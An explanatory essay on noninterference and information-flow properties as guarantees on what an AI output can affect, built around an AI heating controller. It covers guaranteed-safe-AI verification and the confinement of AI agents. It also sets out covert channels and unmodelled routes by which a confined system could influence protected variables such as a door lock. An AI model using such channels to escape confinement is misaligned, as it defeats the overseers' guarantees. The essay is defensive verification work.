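# Noninterference and Information-Flow Properties as Guarantees on What an AI Output Can Affect

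## The confinement question and the vocabulary it needs

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies where information goes inside a system and what it influences. Its best-known property is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated in 1982. It holds when changing the inputs of one source never changes what a given observer receives. Much of the early work aimed to stop programs with access to military secrets from passing anything to people without clearance. Information-flow properties may also be useful in AI safety, where some researchers hope to prove that an AI output, such as a program, a plan or a control signal, meets a specification before anyone acts on it. Such a proof covers only the effects that the specification mentions. The output may have other effects, and an information-flow property is a natural candidate for ruling them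 out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how we might prove things about AI outputs. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The best evidence is a formal proof, but if nobody can find one, the framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

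The world model is unusual in program verification, which ordinarily relates inputs to outputs, for instance by proving that a function returns any given list in sorted order. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether an action leads to somebody coming to harm, so the verifier needs a description of what happens after the output leaves the machine. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. That may be impossible for human users or whole economies, in which case the model would have to come from machine learning. The model can also represent people through *nondeterminism*, where it contains a set of possible behaviours for each person and the proof must hold for all of those behaviours.

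The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and to over-approximate them where feasible, so that it allows for more than can really happen. It does not require a complete model of the world, because the specification determines which effects are relevant. The model can therefore omit a variable that appears nowhere in the specification without violating the definition.

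The framework neither requires nor rules out *boxing*, meaning measures that cut an AI system off from the outside world. It does require every output to pass the verifier before it reaches the world. Only the world model describes what an approved output does after that.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as challenging to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme at first focused narrowly on controlling physical systems, but in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained a move towards general verification tools. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on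 a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme now puts cybersecurity first and plans to move on to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature.

### A heating controller

Suppose an AI controls the heating of flat A in a block of flats. Each hour it picks one of 16 set-points, from 15.0 to 22.5 °C in half-degree steps, and sends it to A's radiator valve. The world model describes the valve, the radiator, the weather and the heat A loses. The specification requires the temperature in A to stay between 15 and 23 °C, and a verifier has proved that it will, whichever set-point the AI picks.

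The *designated variables*, which the output may affect, are A's valve and A's temperature. The *protected variables*, which it must not affect, are the door lock, the temperature of the adjoining flat B, and the building manager's decisions.

The proof is correct, but it holds equally for all 16 set-points, so it doesn't limit anything else that varies with which one is chosen. Heat passes through the shared wall, and B will be warmer when A is at 22.5 °C than when A is at 15 °C. The valve and the lock may share a wireless controller, so a badly handled message to one could disturb the other. The manager may look at the heating log and conclude that A is empty or that the boiler needs replacing.

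Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model by discounting the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 49% over a thirty-day month. The discount applies only to the property that the verifier proved, so it does not measure what happens to flat B.

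The specification could also require B to stay between 15 and 23 °C. This would be useful to whoever lives there, but B's temperature could still follow A's set-points up and down within that range. To specify that the output makes *no difference* to B, one has to compare runs of the system in which the AI picks different set-points and everything else stays the same. Such a requirement is a *hyperproperty*, a property of a set of runs taken together. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties in a safety specification.

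So the framework can accommodate the stronger requirement. But once the specification rules out any effect of the set-point on the lock, the world model has to contain every route from one to the other. A real variable that the model could harmlessly omit under the weaker requirement may now be the one that carries the influence.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service can harm the customer by performing badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson thought that bad performance had no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, but the customer could at least see the wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no trace. The *confinement problem* is how to constrain the service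 so that it cannot leak. Certifying that the results are right does not solve it, because a service can return correct results and still leak the data.

Lampson's examples get less obvious as they go. The service can remember the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can encode data in the bill, which the service's owner has to see. It can also open and close a file that the owner's program is trying to open, with "busy" meaning one and "free" meaning zero. Three such files, one for the data and two for timing, can carry a steady stream of bits. Or the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the message from the changes in speed. That channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

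Lampson sorted these routes into storage, *legitimate channels* such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. The set-point is a legitimate channel, like the bill. It has to leave the AI, something has to act on it, and its form is already restricted to 16 possible values. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures".

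The simplest such measure is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed it as impractical, and a totally isolated heating controller could not operate the heating. The alternative was *masking*, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill in advance, and the supervisor (the trusted core of the operating system) slows the program down or adds spurious disk accesses until its load matches what the customer specified. Masking would work on the time at which the set-point arrives, since the building could release it on the hour however long the AI had taken. It cannot work on the set-point itself, because a building that determined the set-point would not need the AI. Lampson's less demanding fallback, accepting some leakage and bounding the capacity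 of the channel, is still available. All of this assumes that somebody has found the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal proof to the confinement of AI agents. It treats the AI as an arbitrary source of actions, assuming only that each action belongs to a fixed type. The paper proves, in the verification language Dafny, that the software around the AI lets through only permitted events, whatever sequence of actions the AI emits. The proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The verified software reads files only inside a configured folder, calls only approved tools and stops at a step limit. The guarantee depends on *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every outside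 effect available to the AI passes through the verified interface. The guarantee does not cover timing, hardware faults or persuasive content.

For the heating controller, a proof of this kind could show that the software turns each set-point into a command to A's valve and never into a command to the lock. That would be useful, but it would not protect flat B, because the policy permits the command that warms the party wall.

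### Labels and lattices

Checking an output at the boundary controls its immediate effect but not its later ones. Ordinary access control has the same weakness, which *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry the right to read the copy, with every step within somebody's permissions.

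The remedy is to make the restriction travel with the information. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every object a label called a security class. A *can-flow* relation specifies which classes may pass information to which, and a *join* operation gives the class of anything computed from two sources. Denning defines information as flowing from class A to class B whenever information in A "affects the value of" information in B.

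One value can affect another without being copied into it. For example, suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a is 0, set b to 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even when the assignment doesn't happen. Denning called this an *implicit flow*, and a mechanism that checks only for copying will miss it.

Denning argued, largely on grounds of consistency, that the labels should form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above them both and a highest label below them both. If information may flow from a to b and from b to c, forbidding it to flow from a to c is pointless, since a program can get the same result in two steps. So can-flow has to be transitive. A file that mixes medical and financial records needs a label that both kinds of record may flow into, and the join is the lowest such label. A compiler can check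 programs against labels ordered this way. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* gave such a check and named the confinement problem as an important application.

Because permitted flows are transitive, a labelling of this kind that lets the set-point affect the temperature in A, and the temperature in A affect the temperature in B, must also let the set-point affect the temperature in B. Heat does pass from A to B through any ordinary wall, but Denning's model does not cover that flow. It covers flows from operations such as copying, assignment and message sending, and leaves out covert channels.

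### Why an AI output raises a question of integrity

Labels can protect *confidentiality*, by keeping secrets from reaching public places, and *integrity*, by keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted places. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality stops an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity stops the employee from changing their own.

The standard model of confidentiality goes back to Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In Sandhu's compact form, a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so secrets can never move to a lower level.

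MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives the corresponding rules for integrity. Biba's concern was sabotage, meaning improper modification. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many minor programs need to read it, so secrecy would only get in the way, but military logistics depends on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to alter it. A single label cannot express both facts, so Biba gave every program and object a separate integrity level.

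Under his *strict integrity* policy a program may read only objects at or above its own integrity level, and modify only objects at or below it. Write i(x) for the level of x. If a program s reads object o₁ and then modifies object o₂, the rules give

i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁).

The same inequality holds at every link of a longer chain, so information always ends up at or below the integrity level it started from, which proves that nothing passes from low integrity to high. Sandhu points out that Biba's model is equivalent to Bell and LaPadula's, because drawing the lattice with low integrity at the top turns Biba's rules into theirs.

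Confining an AI output is an integrity question in this sense. The output is the untrusted source, and the protected variables are the trusted places it must not reach. The set-point, A's valve and A's temperature get the low label, and the lock, B's temperature and the manager's decisions get the high one. It does not matter here whether the set-point is secret, though if the heating log reveals when A's tenant is away, the tenant has a separate confidentiality problem. The verifier's approval does not make the set-point trusted for every purpose, because it covers only the temperature in A.

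Because the two models mirror each other, methods designed for secrets also apply to integrity. An analyst can treat the AI's choice as the secret and the protected variable as what a public observer sees, then ask whether the observer could learn anything about the choice. One practical difference, as Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, explains, is that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Withholding a secret from a program therefore prevents the program from leaking it, but a heating AI with no information about flat B can still overheat that flat.

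Strict integrity is also often impractical. It would forbid the building manager from reading the heating log at all. Biba described looser policies too. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, so a manager who opened the log could no longer operate the lock. Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, and the rules prevent only direct modification of more trusted objects. The program itself must then check what it reads. All of these rules apply to programs, and Sandhu notes that under the confidentiality model, human users are simply trusted not to leak. A manager who reads the log and uses common sense is in effect working under the ring policy, with no proof that the set-points did not affect the decision.

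## How noninterference is defined and proved

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a *state machine*, a system that is in one state at a time and changes state when a user gives it a command. A user can be a person, a program or a device. One function determines the next state from the current state, the user and the command, and another determines what each user sees in each state. Both are deterministic, so the starting state and the sequence of commands determine every later state and what each user sees in it.

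### Deleting the source's commands

Take any sequence of commands w, and let the source be the user whose influence is in question. To *purge* w is to delete every command that came from the source and leave the others in order. Write P(w) for what remains, and out(w) for what the observer sees after the machine has run through w. The source does not interfere with the observer if

out(w) = out(P(w)) for every sequence w.

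For the heating controller, the source is the AI and the observer is the door lock. Suppose the AI sets 21 °C, the tenant locks the door, and the AI sets 17 °C. The purged sequence contains only the tenant's command. Noninterference requires the lock to end up in the same position after the full sequence as after the purged one, and the same must hold for every other sequence.

Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of such assertions. An assertion can also involve deleting only some of the source's commands, which is useful for designated variables. For example, a policy can require that the AI affect flat A only through its set-point command.

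An equivalent form compares two runs. If two sequences differ only in the source's commands, the observer must see the same thing after both. The purge form implies this because both sequences have the same purged version, and the observer must see the same thing after each as after that version. The converse holds because w and P(w) differ only in the source's commands. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) states the two-run form for programs: two runs that differ only in secret inputs should produce equal public outputs.

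In practice, people often use a weaker test that varies only the input values. Suppose the lock resets whenever two set-points arrive in the same minute. Comparing a run at 15 °C with a run at 22.5 °C, each with one set-point an hour, would not reveal this, but the purge form also covers sequences with extra commands. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* distinguishes noninterference, which concerns whether an observer can detect actions, from *nonleakage*, which concerns the flow of information during a run.

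The boundary drawn around the machine also matters. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, points out that noninterference protects only inputs. A program that turns public seeds into secret keys could publish every key without violating the definition, because none of its inputs were secret. Similarly, if an engineer modelled the heating AI as part of the machine, computing set-points from sensor readings, there would be no AI commands among the inputs to delete, and the assertion would be trivially true. The model therefore has to treat the AI as an outside user that could send any command.

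### Three conditions on single steps

There are infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check them one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer later introduced *unwinding*, which replaces the definition with conditions on single steps. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives a version with a full proof.

The analyst first chooses what it means for two states to look the same to the observer, written s ~ t. This has to be an equivalence relation, so that, for example, if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. Write step(s, a) for the state that follows s after action a. The conditions are:

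- *Output consistency*: if s ~ t, the observer gets the same output in s as in t.
- *Local respect*: if a is one of the source's actions, then s ~ step(s, a).
- *Step consistency*: if s ~ t, then step(s, a) ~ step(t, a), for any action a.

These conditions are enough because, when the full and purged sequences run side by side from the same starting state, their states look the same to the observer after every step. Only the full run takes the source's actions, and by local respect those actions don't change how its state looks to the observer. Both runs take every other action, and by step consistency states that looked the same before the action look the same after it. The final states therefore look the same, however long the sequence is, and by output consistency the observer gets the same output from both.

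Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* needs only the last two conditions. It defines two states as looking the same when the part the observer can see is identical in both, so output consistency holds automatically.

Rushby also showed that for transitive policies, a suitable choice of ~ exists for every secure system, so the method can prove any such system secure. Policies that let influence pass only through a named intermediary need a different purge function. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys machine-checked proofs of information-flow properties for real systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and a model of the KVM hypervisor, which runs several virtual computers on one machine.

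### A proof for the door lock

A small model of the heating example has three state variables: v, the set-point at A's valve; T, the temperature in A; and k, the position of the lock. In the model, the flat heats unrealistically fast, so T reaches v within the hour.

| Command | Who gives it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| set(x) | the AI | v becomes x |
| hour | the building's clock | T becomes v |
| lock | the tenant | k becomes "locked" |
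| unlock | the tenant | k becomes "unlocked" |

The observer sees only k, so we treat two states as looking the same when they have the same k. Output consistency follows immediately. Local respect holds because set(x) changes only v. Step consistency holds because two states with equal k still have equal k after the same command runs in both. The commands set(x) and hour leave k unchanged, while lock and unlock each set it to a fixed value. All three conditions hold, so the AI does not interfere with the lock.

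With 16 set-points and one choice an hour, the AI can send 16²⁴ different sequences in a day, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The proof covers all of these and sequences of any other length, but requires examining only four commands.

Suppose the building adds a safety rule to let people out of an overheating flat. A fifth command, which the building gives every hour after the clock command, unlocks the door if T is above 22 °C. The door starts locked, with v and T both at 18 °C. If the AI sets v to 22.5 °C, the clock command raises T to 22.5 °C and the safety rule unlocks the door. If we delete the AI's command, T stays at 18 °C and the door stays locked.

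The safety rule breaks step consistency. Two states can both have the door locked, and so look the same to the observer, while T is 22.5 °C in one and 18 °C in the other. After the rule runs, they look different.

No choice of view will make the proof work, because the AI can open the door. With a finer view, in which two states look the same only if they agree on both k and T, the safety rule passes, but the clock command fails because it copies v into T. Adding v to the view makes local respect fail, because set(x) changes v.

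The proof for the first four commands applies only to this model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function captures everything users learn from the system, so the proof doesn't cover what users find out in other ways. A real building might also already have the safety rule in firmware that the model leaves out.

### Why a frame condition is weaker

Program verifiers often prove *frame conditions*, which specify what a step may change. "This step writes only v" is a frame condition on set(x). This condition is easy to confuse with noninterference because both seem to guarantee that the AI's command does not affect the lock.

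The frame condition is still true after the safety rule is added, because set(x) still writes only v. It describes only one step and doesn't restrict what a later step does with v. The clock command copies v into T, and the safety rule uses T to decide whether to change k.

In unwinding terms, a frame condition on the AI's commands can establish local respect, but it does not prove step consistency. Adding frame conditions for the other commands would not help, because the clock command already writes only T and the safety rule writes only k, as intended. The problem is what these steps read. Step consistency restricts reading because it requires the new value of everything in the observer's view to depend only on things already in that view.

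Barthe lists the seL4 project's integrity proof, which concerns what a component can modify, separately from its noninterference proof.

### Why one run is not enough

Suppose somebody watches the building for an hour and sees the AI set 22.5 °C, the flat warm up and the door unlock. This could be the building with the safety rule, where the set-point unlocked the door, or one that unlocks the door at eight every morning whatever the temperature, where the AI had no influence on the door. Both buildings can produce the same run, but only the second has noninterference. A monitor that records only one run therefore cannot tell them apart, however much of the state it records.

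A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it when every one of its runs is in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because each run can be checked against the rule on its own. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) therefore define a *hyperproperty* as a set of acceptable systems, with each system represented by the set of all its runs.

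Two runs, such as those at 22.5 °C and 18 °C above, are enough to refute noninterference for a deterministic system. Ordinary verification tools can therefore be used through *self-composition*. The analyst copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, runs the two together, and proves that if the observer's variables match at the start, they match at the end. This is a trace property of the doubled program. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that any *k-safety* hyperproperty, meaning one whose violations can always be demonstrated with k or fewer runs, becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system.

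### Why a reward function cannot in general express it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximise its average return, and the return is normally calculated from one run at a time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the usual definition of a run's return as the discounted sum of the rewards at each step. Training on this average suits trace properties better than hyperproperties.

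For example, suppose we train a lock controller that sees a set-point, which is low or high with equal probability, and then locks or unlocks the door. We want the set-point to have no effect on the controller's choice, and we don't mind whether the door is locked. Let r(low, lock) be the reward for locking when the set-point is low, and so on.

| What the controller does | Average reward | Does the set-point affect the lock? |
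|---|---|---|
| Always locks | ½ [r(low, lock) + r(high, lock)] | No |
| Always unlocks | ½ [r(low, unlock) + r(high, unlock)] | No |
| Locks when low, unlocks when high | ½ [r(low, lock) + r(high, unlock)] | Yes |
| Unlocks when low, locks when high | ½ [r(low, unlock) + r(high, lock)] | Yes |

The first two averages add up to half the sum of all four rewards, and so do the last two. Because these totals are equal, no choice of rewards can make both of the first two controllers, the ones we want, score higher than both of the others. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some sets of acceptable behaviours cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. In the example, scoring the whole run in a more complicated way would not help, because the sums would still match.

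A designer can get round this in two ways. One is to reward a particular controller that happens to have the property, for instance by giving reward only for a locked door. This works, but it demands more than noninterference does. The other is to make the score depend on several runs at once, for example by running the controller on both set-points and penalising any difference. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a general method of the second kind. It expresses the requirement in HyperLTL, a logic for hyperproperties, and computes rewards from how well a tuple of runs satisfies it. In one of its tasks, a medic on a small grid may not enter a burning cell until a firefighter has put the fire out there, so the score has to relate the medic's path to the firefighter's.

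### When the system behaves unpredictably

Real buildings are not deterministic, because radio messages get lost, timers drift and people press buttons. Two runs with the same set-points may differ by chance, so requiring the observer to always see the same thing is too strict.

One response is to consider only what is *possible*. David Sutherland's *nondeducibility* requires every possible sequence of source inputs to be compatible with every possible observation, so the observer can never rule out any input sequence. Ascari and colleagues note that this coincides with noninterference on deterministic systems. One of their examples is a program that adds a random bit to a secret number and publishes whether the sum is odd. Either answer is possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies nondeducibility. If the random bit is fixed at 0, the program violates it, because the output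 reveals whether the secret is odd.

McLean objects that nondeducibility is symmetric. If you can't deduce anything about the input from the observation, you can't deduce anything about the observation from the input. Suppose the AI turns the heating down whenever the door is open. An open door then never occurs with a high set-point, so nondeducibility fails even though the lock influences the heating and not the other way round. The property avoids this problem only if the model allows every input at every moment.

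Under Daryl McCullough's *generalized noninterference*, an analyst can insert or delete source inputs in a possible run, and some possible run must contain the altered inputs and still look the same to the observer. Clarkson and Schneider use a version that requires, for any two runs, a third with the source inputs of the first and the observer's events of the second. This form is harder to test than noninterference on a deterministic machine, because no finite collection of runs can refute it. The missing third run might simply not have been observed yet. Automated reasoning is also harder. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) notes that it is in general undecidable whether any system could satisfy a formula of this shape.

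The more serious problem for AI safety is that "possible" includes "very unlikely". Let x be 1 when the set-point is above 20 °C and 0 otherwise. Let r be a random bit, redrawn each hour, that is 1 with probability 1%. The door opens when exactly one of x and r is 1.

The door opens 1% of the time when the set-point is low and 99% of the time when it is high. All four combinations of set-point and door position can occur, in any order over any number of hours, so both nondeducibility and generalized noninterference hold. Yet the AI can almost always open the door by choosing a high set-point. This example adapts one from Purdue University's lecture *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, in which a message stays nondeducible even though the random bits meant to hide it are 0 with 99% probability.

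*Probabilistic* noninterference requires the source to make no difference to the probabilities. In McLean's formulation, which he calls the Flow Model, the observer's values at time t must satisfy

p(Lₜ | H, L) = p(Lₜ | L),

where H and L are the histories of the source's and the observer's values before t. The door above fails, since its chance of opening is 1% or 99% depending on the set-point. If r were a fair coin, the chance would be 50% either way and the door would pass. It would be a terrible lock, but the set-point would not affect how often it opened.

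Even that depends on the AI not knowing r. If the AI could see the coin before choosing the set-point, it could always pick the x that opens the door. A stricter property, *nondeducibility on strategies*, requires every observation to be possible under every strategy the source might follow, including strategies that react to what the source has seen. This seems the more sensible requirement for a capable AI, which may well find patterns in whatever the designers treated as random.

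### Combining secure parts

McCullough found that a system can lack generalized noninterference even when each of its parts has it, so engineers cannot prove the property for each device separately and conclude that the whole building has it. McLean reports that McCullough therefore rejected the property in favour of a stronger one, *restrictiveness*, which still holds when secure parts are connected.

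A contrived example shows what can go wrong. Let x again be 1 when the set-point is high. A valve controller holds x and generates a fair random bit a, and a boiler controller generates a fair random bit b. They send these bits to each other over a wire the lock cannot read. Then, on a channel the lock can read, the valve controller outputs whether x + a + b is odd, and the boiler controller outputs whether a + b is odd.

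Each device is secure by itself. The valve controller's announcement is equally likely to be odd or even whatever x and b are, because a is random. The boiler controller's announcement is equally likely to be odd or even whatever a is, because b is random. But once the devices are connected, each announcement cancels the random bit that hid the other device's inputs, so the two announcements differ exactly when x is 1. The AI can therefore control a lock that opens when they differ.

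The leak requires messages in both directions. If the boiler controller did not send b to the valve controller, the valve controller would announce only whether x + a is odd. Comparing the announcements would then reveal only whether x + b is odd, and b would still hide x. This is consistent with Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), who proved McCullough's conjecture that combining parts without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a way of combining parts that preserves it when there is feedback.

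In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) worked out which possibilistic properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. If two systems each satisfy generalized noninterference, the combined system also does when one feeds into the other, but not always when the second also feeds back into the first. *Separability*, under which any history on the source's side can occur with any history on the observer's side, holds in both cases. But it forbids influence in either direction, so a heating AI could not even check whether the door was open.

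*Progress-insensitive* noninterference ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program keeps producing output. Practical tools such as Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner enforce it. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two systems can each satisfy this property and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Someone who buys a valve controller and a lock, each separately certified to satisfy it, would still need a proof that the two are secure together.

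## Noninterference read as a claim about causes

The definitions so far compare what an observer receives in different runs of a machine. One can also read them as claims about cause and effect, for example that the AI's set-points have no effect on the lock. This reading is closer to what the people in the building care about. It also makes clear that a causal claim proved for a model of the building may be false of the actual building.

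### Effects and interventions

In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, X has an effect on Y if setting X to different values from outside would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. The theory describes a system with a *structural equation model*. Some variables have an equation that determines them from other variables, perhaps with some randomness. The rest come from outside the model and have only a probability distribution. To *intervene* on X, written do(X := x), is to delete its equation and set X to a chosen value x, leaving every other equation unchanged.

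X has an effect on Y, with other variables W fixed at w, if some two values x₁ and x₂ give

p(Y | do(X := x₁), do(W := w)) ≠ p(Y | do(X := x₂), do(W := w)).

Observing a variable is different from intervening on it. McLean describes a system that must write each user's entry to a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. Anyone who knew the contents of the audit file could predict the public file one step later. McLean does not count this as a leak, because the user's entry determines both files, and a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

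One variable can also affect another while adding little to predictions of it. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that update simultaneously based on their own states and those of their two neighbours. Much of the row settles into a repeating pattern, where a cell's own past predicts its next state almost perfectly. Observing a neighbour there adds almost nothing to the prediction, but forcing the neighbour into a different state would change the cell. Over the whole row, the neighbour on one side supplied an average of 0.08 bits of extra predictive information, while a measure based on interventions gave 0.52 bits. Similarly, if the heating AI followed the same schedule every day, a log of the building might not show an effect that would appear under a different schedule.

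### The equivalence theorem

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that a system has interference exactly when the source's inputs can have a causal effect on the observer's outputs while all other inputs stay fixed. They use the probabilistic form of noninterference, which requires that the source's inputs not change the probabilities of the observer's outputs.

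The proof turns the machine into a structural equation model. At each time step, the model has variables for the source's input, everyone else's input, the machine's state and the outputs. The machine's transition rule becomes the equation for the next state. The users' inputs can depend on earlier outputs, since people and devices react to what they receive.

Now intervene on all the inputs, setting them to a sequence i. This deletes the equations for the users' behaviour and leaves only the machine's own rules. The probability of any outputs is then the same as when the machine simply runs on i:

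p(outputs | do(inputs := i)) = p(outputs when the machine runs on i).

We test for a causal effect by comparing the left-hand side for two input sequences, and for interference by comparing the right-hand side, so there is an effect exactly when there is interference.

The theorem assumes that the machine has finitely many states and a fixed starting state, that no variable causes itself through a loop, and that the outside factors are independent of each other. It also fixes everyone else's inputs, so it ignores influence that passes through their reactions. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, who then sends Google different instructions, which change the adverts the visitor sees. Google alone has no interference in this case, because the definition compares runs with the same instructions from the advertiser, but Google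 and the advertiser considered as one system do have interference.

### A variable that the model omits

An analyst can deal with the advertiser by drawing a larger boundary, but only after thinking of the advertiser. Let U be the AI's output, P a protected variable, and Z something real that the model omits. Suppose that the valve and the lock share a wireless controller, and that high set-points make the valve send so many messages that the controller drops every command to the lock. Let U be 1 when the set-point is high, Z be 1 when the controller is overloaded, and P be 1 when a lock command fails. In the building,

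Z := U and P := Z.

The engineers don't know about the overloading. During a month of trials, the set-point was high 10% of the time and 10% of lock commands failed. They assumed the failures were random, so in their model P is 1 with probability 10%, whatever U is.

| Chance that a lock command fails | In the model | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the trial month | 10% | 10% |
| After do(U := 0) | 10% | 0% |
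| After do(U := 1) | 10% | 100% |

The model satisfies noninterference, so by the theorem U has no causal effect on P in the model. In the building, however, U completely determines P. The model treats the failures as independent noise, but they depend on U. Because the model predicts the right overall failure rate, checking that rate would not have revealed the mistake, but comparing the failures with the set-points would have.

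To get from the model to the building, we need a *closure assumption*. A sufficient one is that, for every output u and any fixed inputs from everyone else, P has the same probabilities after do(U := u) in the building as in the model. Then, for any two outputs u₁ and u₂,

p_building(P | do(u₁)) = p_model(P | do(u₁)) = p_model(P | do(u₂)) = p_building(P | do(u₂)).

The first and last steps use the closure assumption, and the verifier proved the middle step. The assumption requires the model to account for every route by which U affects P, but the model can leave out other things. It can omit street noise, which the set-points don't affect, and the heating bill, if the bill doesn't affect the lock.

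A proof about the model cannot establish closure, because closure concerns things the model does not contain. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar assumption when they require the world model to cover all relevant effects, and Moon and Varshney make one with effect exclusivity.

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) makes the assumption explicit for AI agents that use software tools. Before an agent takes an action, such as adding an index to a database, a verifier uses a causal graph specified in advance to check whether the available data can identify the action's effect on a chosen measure, such as query speed. It then approves the action, rejects it, requests an experiment or abstains. Rovai proves that the probability of approving a harmful action is at most a chosen level α if the graph is correct and some statistical assumptions hold. The verifier approved no harmful actions on a benchmark of 1,890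 simulated cases, but the benchmark supplied the graph. In real use, separate infrastructure would have to maintain the graph and detect when it goes out of date. Approval also wouldn't rule out effects on anything other than the chosen measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee, as with the discount for errors at each step. But engineers who have never thought of the overloading may underestimate that uncertainty. Another is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but a list of what the model contains doesn't show what is missing. The third is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it should also be possible to build accurate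 enough models. This seems less convincing for noninterference, because an AI trying to disable the lock needs to know about only one route, whereas the verifier needs a model that includes all of them.

They also suggest verifying world models against the laws of physics, but acknowledge that many safety questions depend on facts that physics alone doesn't supply. An engineer could not learn from the laws of physics, for example, that the valve and the lock share a controller. The top level of their scale of world models uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Noninterference with a physical lock could not meet that standard, because some possible worlds contain a Z.

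### When a designated variable affects a protected one

Noninterference can also fail because of variables included in the model. Let D be a designated variable, such as the temperature in flat A. If D affects P, then U will usually affect P through D, as when the safety rule unlocked the door above 22 °C. Heat that reaches flat B through the wall raises the same problem. The property fails unless the specification declares this flow permitted.

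One way to declare the flow is to require that U has no effect on P when D is fixed. For every value d and any two outputs u₁ and u₂,

p(P | do(U := u₁), do(D := d)) = p(P | do(U := u₂), do(D := d)).

The building with the safety rule satisfies this. If something else keeps the flat at 18 °C, changing the set-point does not affect the door. But the AI can still open the door by heating the flat, so whoever declares the flow needs a separate reason to think it is acceptable.

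I said "usually" because effects do not always chain together.

Soloviev and Halpern (2021), in *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements*, point out that direct dependence is not transitive. Suppose a sprinkler in flat A opens at 68 °C. The set-point affects the temperature and the temperature affects the sprinkler, but no set-point can heat the flat to 68 °C, so the set-point has no effect on the sprinkler. U affects P through D only if two possible outputs produce values of D that lead to different values of P. An ordinary safety proof can therefore help establish noninterference, here by showing that the temperature stays below 23 °C. But that proof again relies on the model. If the model leaves out fires, the proof does not rule out an effect during one, when a warmer flat might reach 68 °C sooner.

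### Over-approximating what the model omits

An obvious response to the closure problem is to treat Z as nondeterministic, as Dalrymple and colleagues do with people, and require the proof to hold whatever Z does.

This works well for ordinary safety properties. If a proof shows that flat B stays between 15 and 23 °C whatever Z does, it will stay there in reality, because Z's real behaviour is one of those the proof covers. For noninterference, the result depends on whether Z's behaviour may vary with U.

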